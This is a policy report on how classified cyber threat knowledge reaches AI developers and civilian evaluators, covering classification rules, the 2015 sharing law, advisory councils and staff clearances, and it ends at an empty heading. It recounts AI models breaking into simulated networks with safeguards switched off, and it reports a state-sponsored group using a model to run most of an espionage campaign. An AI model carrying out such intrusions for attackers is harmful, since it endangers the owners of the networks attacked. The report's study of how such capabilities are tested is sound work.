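# Channels for passing classified cyber threat knowledge to AI developers and civilian evaluators

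## What the agencies know, what an AI cyber test needs, and why the two are kept apart

Intelligence agencies hold secret knowledge of tradecraft, the methods, tools and working habits of people skilled at breaking into computer networks. They get it partly by watching foreign attackers and partly by breaking into foreign networks themselves. AI companies and the civilian bodies that test AI models now have a use for this knowledge, because they have to judge how far a model can carry out an intrusion or help a person do so. This judgement, called an AI cyber assessment here, requires some understanding of what real intrusions involve, but most of the people who make it work without access to classified files.

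Governments have several ways of passing such knowledge to AI developers and civilian evaluators, from a 2015 law on information sharing to secret tests that give a developer little more than a score. These channels differ in what information gets through, whether a tester can use it, and who controls the sharing.

In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence, including by hacking, and helps defend the government's most sensitive systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers work with it voluntarily,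 according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. The extra S comes from the center's new official name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes the wider federal switch from "artificial" to "super" intelligence that led to the new name.

Britain's counterpart to CAISI is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models. It can ask for advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive and public-facing arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

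### Five kinds of secret knowledge

Threat indicators are technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address or the fingerprint of a harmful file. They are the easiest kind of threat knowledge to share, but they become outdated the fastest because an attacker can change servers in an afternoon.

Knowledge of attackers' methods covers how a group gets in, how it moves from one machine to the next, which tools it builds for itself and how it avoids notice. Knowledge of intentions and targets covers which groups want to get into which systems and what they would do once inside. An agency often learns this from intercepted messages or a human source.

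An agency can also know how long a skilled team takes on each step of an operation and where it gets stuck, both from watching foreign teams and from its own operations. This knowledge is less obvious but perhaps more valuable for AI testing. The last kind is knowledge of undisclosed software flaws, or zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so cannot fix. A single intelligence report may well mix several of these kinds of knowledge, which is one reason releasing the harmless part takes work.

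### The parts of an assessment

An AI cyber assessment consists roughly of a threat model, a set of tasks, a human baseline, a threshold and a verdict. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives the fullest public account of how companies put these together in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

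The threat model describes who might attack what, and by which steps. The Forum advises companies to write out the whole sequence of an attack and look for the bottlenecks, the steps where help from a model would matter most. It recommends drawing on public sources: MITRE ATT&CK, an open catalogue of attackers' techniques; M-Trends, a report that the security firm Mandiant bases on break-ins it has investigated; and well-known disasters such as the NotPetya attack. In the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) criticized existing efforts as ad hoc and lacking systematic reasoning about the phases of an attack.

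Tasks range from quiz questions to "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string, to simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 AISI reported on a range with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company network. Anthropic's model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

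The human baseline is what people manage without the model. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours for that range. A controlled trial is a stricter way to get a baseline. One group gets the model, and another gets only ordinary tools such as a search engine. The difference between their results is the uplift, or how much better or faster an attacker does with the model than without it.

The threshold is the level of ability at which a company has promised to act, such as by adding safeguards or holding a model back. The wording varies a good deal between companies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's summary, Amazon's threshold depends on whether a model gives "material uplift" to a moderately skilled person. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes, among other things, a model that can devise and execute a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. The Forum acknowledges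 that nobody has settled what counts as "significant" uplift or as state-of-the-art security in the target. It advises basing the verdict on several evaluations together, because a single result is rarely conclusive.

The newest example shows most of these parts at once. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest in a series of ranges. AISI says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it built the series in consultation with NCSC. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as an imitation of the network of a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and NCSC helped to review its security architecture. Nobody planted a way in, and the models started with a connection to the network but no passwords.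 They had to obtain a scrambled copy (a "hash") of the administrator's password for the research domain.

AISI had spent five months on the range. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

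The caveats show where better knowledge of real operations would help. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off. The range's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to alarms. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test also did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker.

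Which secrets, then, could change which part?

| Kind of knowledge | Part of an assessment it could change | Nearest open substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Threat indicators | Hardly any; at most, the alarms that a range's defensive software raises | Commercial and shared threat feeds |
| Attackers' methods | Tasks: which steps to include, and whether a noisy success should count | MITRE ATT&CK, incident reports, hired intruders |
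| Intentions and targets | Threat model, and through it the threshold: whose attacks matter, and on what | Past attacks, public government warnings |
| Working times | Human baseline, and so the size of any uplift | Professionals timed on the same task |
| Undisclosed flaws | Tasks: a model cannot have memorised the answer | New flaws that the testers find themselves |

A 20-hour estimate for a task is a sensible guess about a competent professional. A state's best team might be much faster, so the model would help that team less than the test suggests. Or the team might lose most of its time on a step that outsiders think is easy, and a model that speeds up that step would help it more than a total score shows. Testers cannot tell which is true without the team's record of working times.

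### Whether open expertise is enough

There is a reasonable argument that AI cyber tests don't need classified knowledge. Private firms that investigate break-ins, or stage them for paying clients, already have a great deal of tradecraft, and AISI hired one of these firms to help with its hardest test. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes an industry that was redesigning its hacking tests before the US government began to rethink its own. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly assessed a Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the model's score on ExploitBench, a benchmark that gives a model a known flaw and measures whether it can build a working attack, which requires no secret intelligence. Evaluators can also hire people to provide a human baseline. *Comparing AI Agents to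 Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared agents with working professionals in a live environment, arguing that common benchmarks miss much of the complexity of real networks.

The agencies' own public warnings lend this view some support. When the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform hacking within months, CyberScoop noted that their statement did not specifically cite classified sources and that much of the reasoning matched what outside experts had been saying for months. The agencies may have had secret grounds that they left out.

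The opposing view starts from a gap in the companies' threat models. Companies mostly use their frameworks to assess whether a model would turn a novice into a competent attacker. The frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced groups, though the Frontier Model Forum concedes that these groups may be able to do the greatest harm. Public sources also contain little about them, because an incident report exists only if somebody noticed the intruder. Intelligence agencies have the best chance of knowing about the groups that nobody else notices.

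Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) that companies need government threat intelligence to ground theoretical risks in real data and to design safeguards that work. Without shared data, in her view, the United States cannot evaluate models against the threats it faces. But her case is strongest for biological, chemical and nuclear risks, where real examples are rare and the details highly sensitive. She grants that cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, and that the structures for sharing information about them are more developed, at least at the unclassified level.

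On present evidence, open expertise looks sufficient for building hard tasks and for finding that a model has crossed the kind of threshold companies have written. If a model breaks into a hardened network unaided, no secret baseline would change that finding. Open expertise looks much weaker for judging how much the same model would help a capable state, or which targets that state would choose. This gap is narrower than talk of "classified walls" implies, but it may well become more important, because once models pass every range that civilians can build, the remaining questions are mostly about skilled attackers and live defenders.

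### Why a useful fact can be unreleasable

*Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the American rules for classifying information. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees them. An official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, it falls into one of eight categories, and the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The level depends on the harm to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The categories that cover tradecraft are intelligence activities, sources and methods; cryptology; and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.

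To see a classified item, a person needs a clearance (formally, a favourable finding of eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know that particular item. Newcomers tend to overlook the last condition. An engineer at an AI company with a Top Secret clearance may not browse classified material freely; somebody has to decide that the engineer's work requires the item.

By default, an agency that receives classified information from another may pass it on to anyone in government, or to another US entity, that meets those conditions. The agency that produced the information can mark it as requiring prior consent, a restriction called originator control. If NSA has marked a report this way, CISA has to ask NSA before sharing it with an AI company, even if the report would help the company and someone there is cleared to receive it.

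"Sources and methods" are the ways an agency obtains information, and the need to protect them explains most of the secrecy that looks absurd from outside. Suppose an agency knows how long a foreign team takes to get from its first foothold to control of a network because it is reading the team's internal messages. The figure alone would improve an evaluator's baseline without revealing any hacking technique. But if it leaked, the team might realize that someone was reading its messages and change how it communicates, and the agency would lose everything else it learns from them. Sharing an undisclosed flaw carries a different risk. Each additional person who knows about the flaw makes it more likely to be leaked or fixed, and an agency that uses it would then lose that way into its targets' systems.

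A test task that reproduces a classified technique is as secret as the technique, because Executive Order 13526 requires anyone who extracts or summarises classified information to carry its markings forward. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals a connection that the individual items do not. For example, a list of well-known techniques could qualify if an agency had picked them because a particular foreign service favours them. Agencies must also control any computer system that processes classified information, which for an AI test includes the machines that run the model.

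Some of the order's provisions favor wider release. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one. Classifiers should, whenever practicable, prepare a version at the lowest level possible. Some intelligence reports do this with a "tear line", below which the text is fit for wider release. In an emergency, an agency head may disclose classified information to people without clearances to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland, but a routine model test would hardly qualify.

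### Four powers

Control over this knowledge is distinct from control over AI models, though the two are easily confused. Four separate powers are involved: holding the knowledge, designing the test, seeing the result, and deciding what follows from it. A Tech Policy Press commentary on President Trump's June 2026 AI order raised much the same questions about who evaluates the most powerful systems, on what terms, and who learns the evaluators' conclusions.

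An agency that gives advice draws on knowledge it controls, and perhaps gains some influence over the test's design. Oversight is the power to decide what happens as a result. In the Zero Energy case, NCSC advised on the range, and AISI ran the test and published the result. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" and released it two weeks earlier. NCSC then addressed the possible victims in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a post on how AI progress changes the risks for every organisation.

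The United States divides these powers differently. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's role is to lead "unclassified evaluations" and work with the intelligence agencies on methods, so it helps design tests and sees results. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), NSA's director decides which models have passed a classified threshold of hacking ability, though the order creates no power to license them.

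A government can also use its power to decide with very little of the other three. According to Hersman, the US government forced Anthropic to take down its Mythos 5 model and Fable 5, the version with safeguards, on 12 June 2026. Anthropic disputed the grounds, which it described as one narrow way around the safeguards, and restored both models on 30 June after an agreement. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" because the two sides had no shared factual basis and made up the rules as they went.

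## The 2015 sharing law and the government-industry councils

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, usually called CISA 2015 to distinguish it from the agency CISA, is the broadest American law on passing threat knowledge between government and companies. Congress wrote it mostly to get companies to share information. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, illustrates the earlier problem with the ILOVEYOU virus. In May 2000, an information-sharing body for financial firms knew about the virus hours before the government did but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. A company that reported a weakness then risked antitrust scrutiny, shareholder lawsuits and exposing its secrets to competitors.

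The Act also deals with knowledge that moves the other way, from agencies to companies. This is the part that could help AI testers.

### What agencies have to do

The Act orders the Director of National Intelligence, the secretaries of Homeland Security and Defense, and the Attorney General to write joint sharing procedures. These must promote the timely sharing of classified threat indicators and "defensive measures" (roughly, ways to detect or stop an attack) with appropriately cleared representatives of outside organizations. They must also promote the timely sharing of threat information that agencies may declassify and material that was never classified.

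An article in Lawfare argues that this in effect creates a federal duty to share, making sharing the default so that agencies no longer begin by arguing over what intelligence they might lose. The Act's text does not go that far. All the procedures must be consistent with protecting classified information and intelligence sources and methods. The declassification clause covers only what an agency may declassify, and it does not change who makes that decision. Under the Act, receiving one indicator also gives a company no right to similar information later. An AI company that wants NSA's figures on how long a foreign team takes to move through a network can therefore request them under a procedure but cannot demand them.

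One provision does favor companies: an agency can't rely on the Act to withhold indicators until a company hands over some of its own.

Auditors have mostly found that agencies complied with the Act. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reports that all seven responsible agencies had developed the required procedures. An earlier audit found shortfalls at the agencies with the most tradecraft. According to MeriTalk, the Defense Department's inspector general found that NSA, Cyber Command and two other defense bodies had each taken substantial steps but none had fully implemented the Act. Cyber Command lacked agency-level procedures for sharing indicators.

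The number of cleared recipients is modest. The Homeland Security inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reports that CISA maintained 1,991 active clearances for people across the whole private sector in 2024, up from 1,819 a year earlier.

The same review found that CISA had classified its indicators properly. CISA's analysts created indicators from sections of original reports and gave each one the same classification as its source. But if the agency that wrote the original had classified it too highly, the analysts would have copied the mistake and still passed the audit.

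### What companies get for sharing

A company that shares indicators or defensive measures under the Act is immune from lawsuits over the sharing, and courts must promptly dismiss them. Companies may also exchange indicators, or help each other against a threat, without breaking antitrust law. The information they share with government is exempt from federal and state public-records laws. Regulators may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities or to bring enforcement actions, but they may draw on it when writing new rules on the security of information systems.

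When a company sends an indicator to the federal government electronically, the immunity generally applies only if the company uses the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. There are exceptions for follow-up discussion of an indicator the company has already shared, and for reports to its own regulator. An AI developer that emails an indicator directly to NSA or CAISI would probably keep the public-records exemption but lose the immunity. Congress also barred the president from choosing the Defense Department, including NSA, to run an intake channel.

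This was a deliberate choice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the main concerns in the 2015 debate were privacy and how the government would use shared information. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that is not directly related to a threat, and recent inspector-general reviews have found no violations of this requirement. But the arrangement sends companies to a civilian department, while the people best placed to interpret a strange result from an AI test may well be at NSA.

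### Would attacker timings or test results count?

The protections apply only to cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, so a lot depends on what these terms cover. The U.S. Code now keeps both definitions in section 650 of title 6. An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify any of the following:

- malicious reconnaissance
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
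- a vulnerability itself
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into opening the way
- an attacker's remote control of a system
- the actual or potential harm from an incident
- any other attribute of a threat, if no other law forbids disclosing it

This is much wider than the everyday sense of the term. Attackers' methods fit, and so do undisclosed flaws.

It is less clear whether the law covers attacker timings. The time a particular group needs to take over a network could count as "any other attribute" of the threat it poses. An average over many groups describes attackers in general, so a lawyer could reasonably doubt that it is necessary to identify any threat. The information must also serve a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting an information system or the data on it. Timings used as a human baseline for an AI test do this only indirectly, by helping a developer decide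 which safeguards a model needs.

Among the clauses on agencies' procedures, the one on declassified material covers information relating to threats in general, while the one on classified sharing with cleared people covers only indicators and defensive measures. If timings are not indicators, the Act supports publishing them after declassification more clearly than showing them to a cleared engineer while they are still classified. An agency could still show them to the engineer under the ordinary classification rules, which don't depend on this Act.

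Most evaluation results probably fall outside the Act's definition of an indicator. Even if a model breaks into a test network in every run, the tester owns the network and agreed to the attack, and the score measures what the model can do rather than a threat to anyone's system. If the model discovers a flaw in real commercial software during the test, that flaw is an indicator. A method of getting around a model's safeguards is a less clear case. It defeats a control, but the Act refers to controls that protect an information system from harm, and a safeguard against misuse mostly protects other people's systems.

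Evidence that someone has misused a model fits the 2015 law more easily. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. The internet addresses and methods used in such a campaign would be ordinary indicators under the law.

CNAS complains that not knowing which AI matters the Act covers discourages companies from sharing. It notes that the Department of Homeland Security's guidance, updated in November 2025, does not mention AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act itself does not specifically address AI. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 experts' concern that uncertainty about liability was a key reason for reluctance to share information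 about AI tools.

Congress has had proposals to fix this. *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a House bill that would have renewed the Act for ten years with fairly minor amendments on AI. CNAS wants the Act to cover signs of distillation, in which a competitor systematically questions a model and trains its own model on the answers. This change would help companies report attacks on their models, but it would not settle whether the Act covers test scores.

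### The automated feed

The Act's most visible product is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free feed that CISA has run since 2016. Participants sign an agreement and connect a server that exchanges unclassified indicators with other machines in real time. According to the Congressional Research Service, an agency can contribute an indicator it collected through a classified operation, as long as the information itself is unclassified.

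DHS OIG's figures for the feed show large swings:

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Federal participants | Other participants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 1,732,389 | 33 | 155 |
| 2018 | 4,407,831 | 33 | 219 |
| 2019 | 4,584,463 | 45 | 223 |
| 2020 | 12,041,366 | 52 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9,888,099 | 21 | 129 |
| 2022 | 809,844 | 18 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1,052,596 | 17 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10,281,582 | 18 | 87 |

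The feed's volume is a poor measure of its health, because single members caused the biggest changes. Volume fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that CISA partly blamed a federal partner that had stopped sharing over security concerns. That partner had supplied about nine million items. Volume recovered in 2024 mainly because one private cybersecurity platform joined that March. It accounted for 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the federal collection. The Congressional Research Service still describes the feed as carrying primarily government indicators, which is hard to reconcile with these percentages.

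The number of participants is a better guide, and it fell by 65 percent from 2020 to 2024. DHS OIG faulted CISA for inadequate outreach. The quality of the information was a problem even while membership was growing. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in improving it during 2019 and 2020, and Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the finding that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". For the 2025 review, only 10 of the 135 participants that the auditors approached gave feedback. They called the feed useful, but none was a federal agency.

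Classification also hinders sharing. A joint inspectors-general report covering 2021 and 2022 lists it as a barrier, along with agencies' reluctance to share widely, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. GAO's 2025 summary mentions plans to make it easier to extract and release the unclassified parts of indicators held on classified systems. Even if those plans worked perfectly, they would only give an AI evaluator more indicators, which are of little use in an assessment.

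The feed costs about $1 million a month, which is cheap by federal standards. CISA told the inspector general that it had authority to operate the feed whether or not the Act expired, as long as it had the money, CyberScoop reported.

### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress let the Act expire on 30 September 2025, at the end of its ten-year term. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned that losing the Act's protections might discourage sharing. On 12 November, Congress extended the Act to 30 January 2026 in the bill that ended a government shutdown (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*). The Act lapsed again from 31 January to 3 February.

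The next extension ran to 30 September 2026. According to the law firm Wiley Rein, it also applied retroactively from the original expiry date, so it covered the gaps. A company deciding in October 2025 whether to share information could not have relied on that retroactive coverage. On 2 September 2026, a further stopgap, Public Law 119-103, moved the deadline to 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

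On 1 November, 35 business groups led by the Business Roundtable asked Congress to extend CISA 2015 for ten more years through the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, quotes their argument that AI sharply shortens the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack. The groups wrote that defenders therefore have to share information faster, and that their speed "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides."

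The House version of the defense bill extends the sharing law for ten years, and the Senate version does not. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Paul will support a long renewal only if it includes provisions to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is about the agency CISA rather than the sharing law. Senators Gary Peters and Mike Rounds have pushed for ten years without conditions, and senior cyber officials in the Trump administration also want a straightforward extension. In late November, the deadline for renewal was still 11 December.

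A CNAS commentary cites a legislative staffer's estimate that letting the 2015 Act expire might cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90 percent, but no public measurement supports that figure. The commentary itself predicted a sharp decline without the Act's legal protections. Michael Daniel, who co-wrote it and heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing body for security firms, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension, according to Bureaucracy Times. His observation is compatible with the prediction, since the Act has been in force for most of the period and companies may have expected Congress to revive it when it lapsed. Still, it is the only directly relevant observation, and it points to a smaller effect than the staffer's estimate.

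A third lapse would not stop an agency from sharing classified information with a cleared person, because the rules for that come from *Executive Order 13526*. It would mainly affect what companies send to government and to each other, including their work with CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and the planned sharing center for AI. On 12 November a federal AI task force discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. According to EconoTimes, it also discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but it adopted no new protection.

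### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

CISA 2015 protects the exchange of information. For almost two decades, a separate legal framework, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), covered the meetings in which companies and agencies plan and give advice. The Department of Homeland Security set up CIPAC in a Federal Register notice of March 2006. Companies in a sector such as energy, finance or information technology formed one council, the agencies responsible for the sector formed another, and the two could meet under CIPAC.

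The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when an agency sets up or uses a group of outsiders to get collective advice. It generally requires the agency to announce the group's meetings, open them to the public and make the records available. Few companies would describe their weak points under those conditions. Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act lets the secretary of homeland security exempt a committee from these rules, and the department used it for the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The exemption allowed private discussion but did not give companies immunity from lawsuits, so they also valued the 2015 Act.

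The department ended CIPAC in March 2025. When the 2015 Act lapsed that October, companies had neither form of legal protection for about six weeks. In February 2026, several large operators, including JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy, founded their own group, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Geller (2026), in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, connects the move to a loss of faith in the government's willingness and ability to help.

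The department's replacement for CIPAC is ANCHOR-CI, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience, with "CI" for critical infrastructure. The reported complaint is that companies have lost legal cover they had under CIPAC. How serious that loss is depends on what a meeting is for. The 1972 law does not apply when officials and companies only exchange facts, or when each person gives an individual opinion. Even where the law does apply, an agency may close a session that deals with classified information or trade secrets. The government therefore has a fair legal answer to the complaint on secret briefings about attackers, since these never depended on CIPAC's exemption.

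The answer is weaker for joint advice. If AI developers and agencies used a council to agree on which attacks a model test should include, or how much hacking ability should trigger safeguards, they would be making the kind of collective recommendation the 1972 law was written to cover. Without an exemption, the department would have to announce those meetings and justify closing them, and companies would have to assume some of what they said could become public.

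## Cleared staff inside AI companies

The 2015 Act and council meetings do not entitle anyone at a company to see classified information. The company needs an employee with a clearance, and an AI developer that has one can in principle have someone with classified threat knowledge working near the people who write its cyber tests. Getting someone cleared is slow but routine. Sharing what that person learns is harder, because an employee who has learned why a test is wrong is usually not allowed to tell the colleagues who are building it.

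### From sponsor to read-in

People cannot apply for an American security clearance on their own. A federal agency must decide that it has a reason to show them classified information, and for company staff the reason is usually a contract. The agency that needs the work sponsors the company for a facility clearance, which is a finding that the company may receive classified information and, where approved, store it. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide from a job board for cleared workers, lists the lack of an obvious genuine need for classified access among the top reasons these requests fail. An AI company that wants access to improve its own tests, but has no government work that requires it, could easily fail for that reason.

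The government also looks at who owns and runs the company, and the key managers need clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most of this work, tells applicants that it cannot give a timeline because there are many variables.

An employee who will do the classified work fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, finances, travel and past addresses. DCSA investigates the answers, and adjudicators then decide whether the person is eligible. ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site that also reports news, gives the latest average times for defense contractors' staff:

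| Stage | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

Official figures from earlier in 2026 are much lower. The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, on the government's reform of vetting, gives 44 days for a Secret investigation and 57 for Top Secret, but it leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. If the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret investigations average 57 days and all of them average 97, the remaining tenth must average about 457 days, or 15 months. This estimate is rough because the two sources cover different periods and perhaps different applicants. AI companies employ many people who have lived abroad or have close relatives there, and investigators generally need longer for them.

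Refusals are rare. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record an official's statement in March 2026 that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably.

Before seeing classified material, the employee signs a lifelong nondisclosure agreement. The employee also needs an approved room, because classified papers and computers can't be kept in an ordinary office. Industry representatives told the same committee that accrediting a facility takes 12 to 18 months. Approving a classified computer system takes 64 days on average. AISI spent five months on its hardest cyber range, so two or three generations of tests could pass before a company that starts without a room can keep a classified document on its premises.

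The last step is the read-in. Much of what NSA learns from intercepted messages is sensitive compartmented information, which agencies divide into compartments to protect the way they obtained it. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give an employee access to a compartment. To read the employee in, an official has to nominate them, explain the compartment's rules and get another signature. Contractors complained at the March meeting that they had been asking for over a year, without progress, to do more of these briefings themselves. An Air Force pilot project has cut the processing time by 60 to 80 percent, which a Pentagon official valued at about $100 million a year in recovered working time. Read-ins matter for AI tests because if an agency learned a foreign team's working times by reading the team's messages, it would probably keep them in a compartment.

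### Clearances without a contract

The Department of Homeland Security runs a separate program for people whose companies hold no classified contract. It dates from 2006 and is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure learn about threats to their own systems. The department's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Private Sector Clearance Program* (2018) describes the steps. A federal official, such as one of the department's liaisons to an industry, nominates a person and helps complete a form explaining why that person needs a clearance. A senior official approves the nomination or sends it back. The department collects the person's Social Security number and date of birth only after approval, and the nominee then submits fingerprints and the usual security questionnaire. The department's security office makes the final decision on the clearance, which is normally Secret.

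CISA now handles the program, which also covers state, local and tribal officials. CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) estimated about 550 requests a year, down from an earlier estimate of 660. Candidates must have a need to know and either sit on an industry's coordinating council or have a job protecting infrastructure. Participants are unpaid.

An AI developer's staff could qualify for security clearances. The statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §662* requires the secretary of homeland security to open the application process to members of sector councils, information-sharing groups, infrastructure operators and anyone else the secretary selects. An engineer who defends the company's servers is an obvious candidate. The case is less obvious for one who tests whether a model could help somebody attack a power company, though an official who wanted to nominate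 that engineer could probably justify the nomination.

A contractor's clearance can come with a room, a classified computer and access to compartments, while a Homeland Security clearance normally covers one person at Secret level, who goes to a government office for briefings. Those briefings may be enough to learn which groups are interested in which targets and improve a threat model, but they are unlikely to provide the working times that a human baseline needs. To get those times, an AI company needs a sponsor among the security agencies, perhaps through the direct NSA partnerships under National Security Presidential Memorandum 11.

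### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* covers the use of its models on the classified systems of the Defense Department, which now goes by that name. The company promises cleared engineers to help the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop." These people are well suited to judge a model, but their stated job is to support the military's use of OpenAI's models, and being cleared for one contract doesn't automatically give them a need to know how foreign hackers operate.

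Most of the other known hires relate to espionage. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* investigation from November. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, watching the company's own staff. In its stock market filing, Anthropic warns of applicants who seek jobs under false identities.

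The same article lists more senior people. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. People this senior know whom to call at an agency, and they can tell a company's leaders when a concern justifies a formal request.

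Their past posts don't give them current access, though, because an agency still has to determine that they need to know the information. The government has also been removing clearances from some former intelligence chiefs who sit on company boards. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, industry representatives complained in March that they had received no formal guidance on the relevant executive orders, some of which dated from January 2025.

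None of these disclosures describes a cleared employee using classified threat knowledge to build or correct a model test. This may still happen, but companies have little reason to publicize it.

Former agency hackers probably help with tests in a less formal way. Someone who has spent ten years breaking into networks will notice that a test network is too tidy, or that it has fewer leftover accounts than a real administrator would leave, and can say so without relying on any document. The lifelong promise of secrecy covers particular techniques and operations, but not general skill. The boundary is blurry, but a former employee who is unsure about a text can ask their old agency to review it before sharing it. Much of what is needed to improve a test network may be general skill, though there is little public evidence on this.

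### Knowing why a test is wrong

Suppose an AI company's test of its model awards most of its points for getting through a network's outer defenses. An engineer at the company, who is cleared to see classified intelligence, learns that a certain foreign team gets through such defenses in an afternoon, then spends three weeks working out which of several thousand machines hold anything worth stealing. A model that could do that sorting in an hour would save the team almost three weeks, but the test hardly measures this ability. The engineer's colleagues are about to report that the model gives skilled attackers little help.

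The engineer can't explain the mistake, because even an informal paraphrase is a disclosure. Advice to triple the points for the search stage could also be a disclosure if its only basis is the classified report. Colleagues can also work things out from the timing. If a test lead returns from an NSA briefing and reorders the task list the next morning, they will have a fair idea of what the briefing was about.

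Secrecy also removes the usual way of catching errors. People who build tests question each other's evidence, and when it is weaker than its owner thought, they settle on a smaller change. An engineer who cannot state the evidence cannot have colleagues check it, and intelligence reports are sometimes wrong, or right about one team and wrong about the next. The colleagues have to defer to the engineer's clearance or ignore it. If an engineer who normally reviews the tests stays quiet, colleagues may well take the silence for approval.

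### What the employee may do

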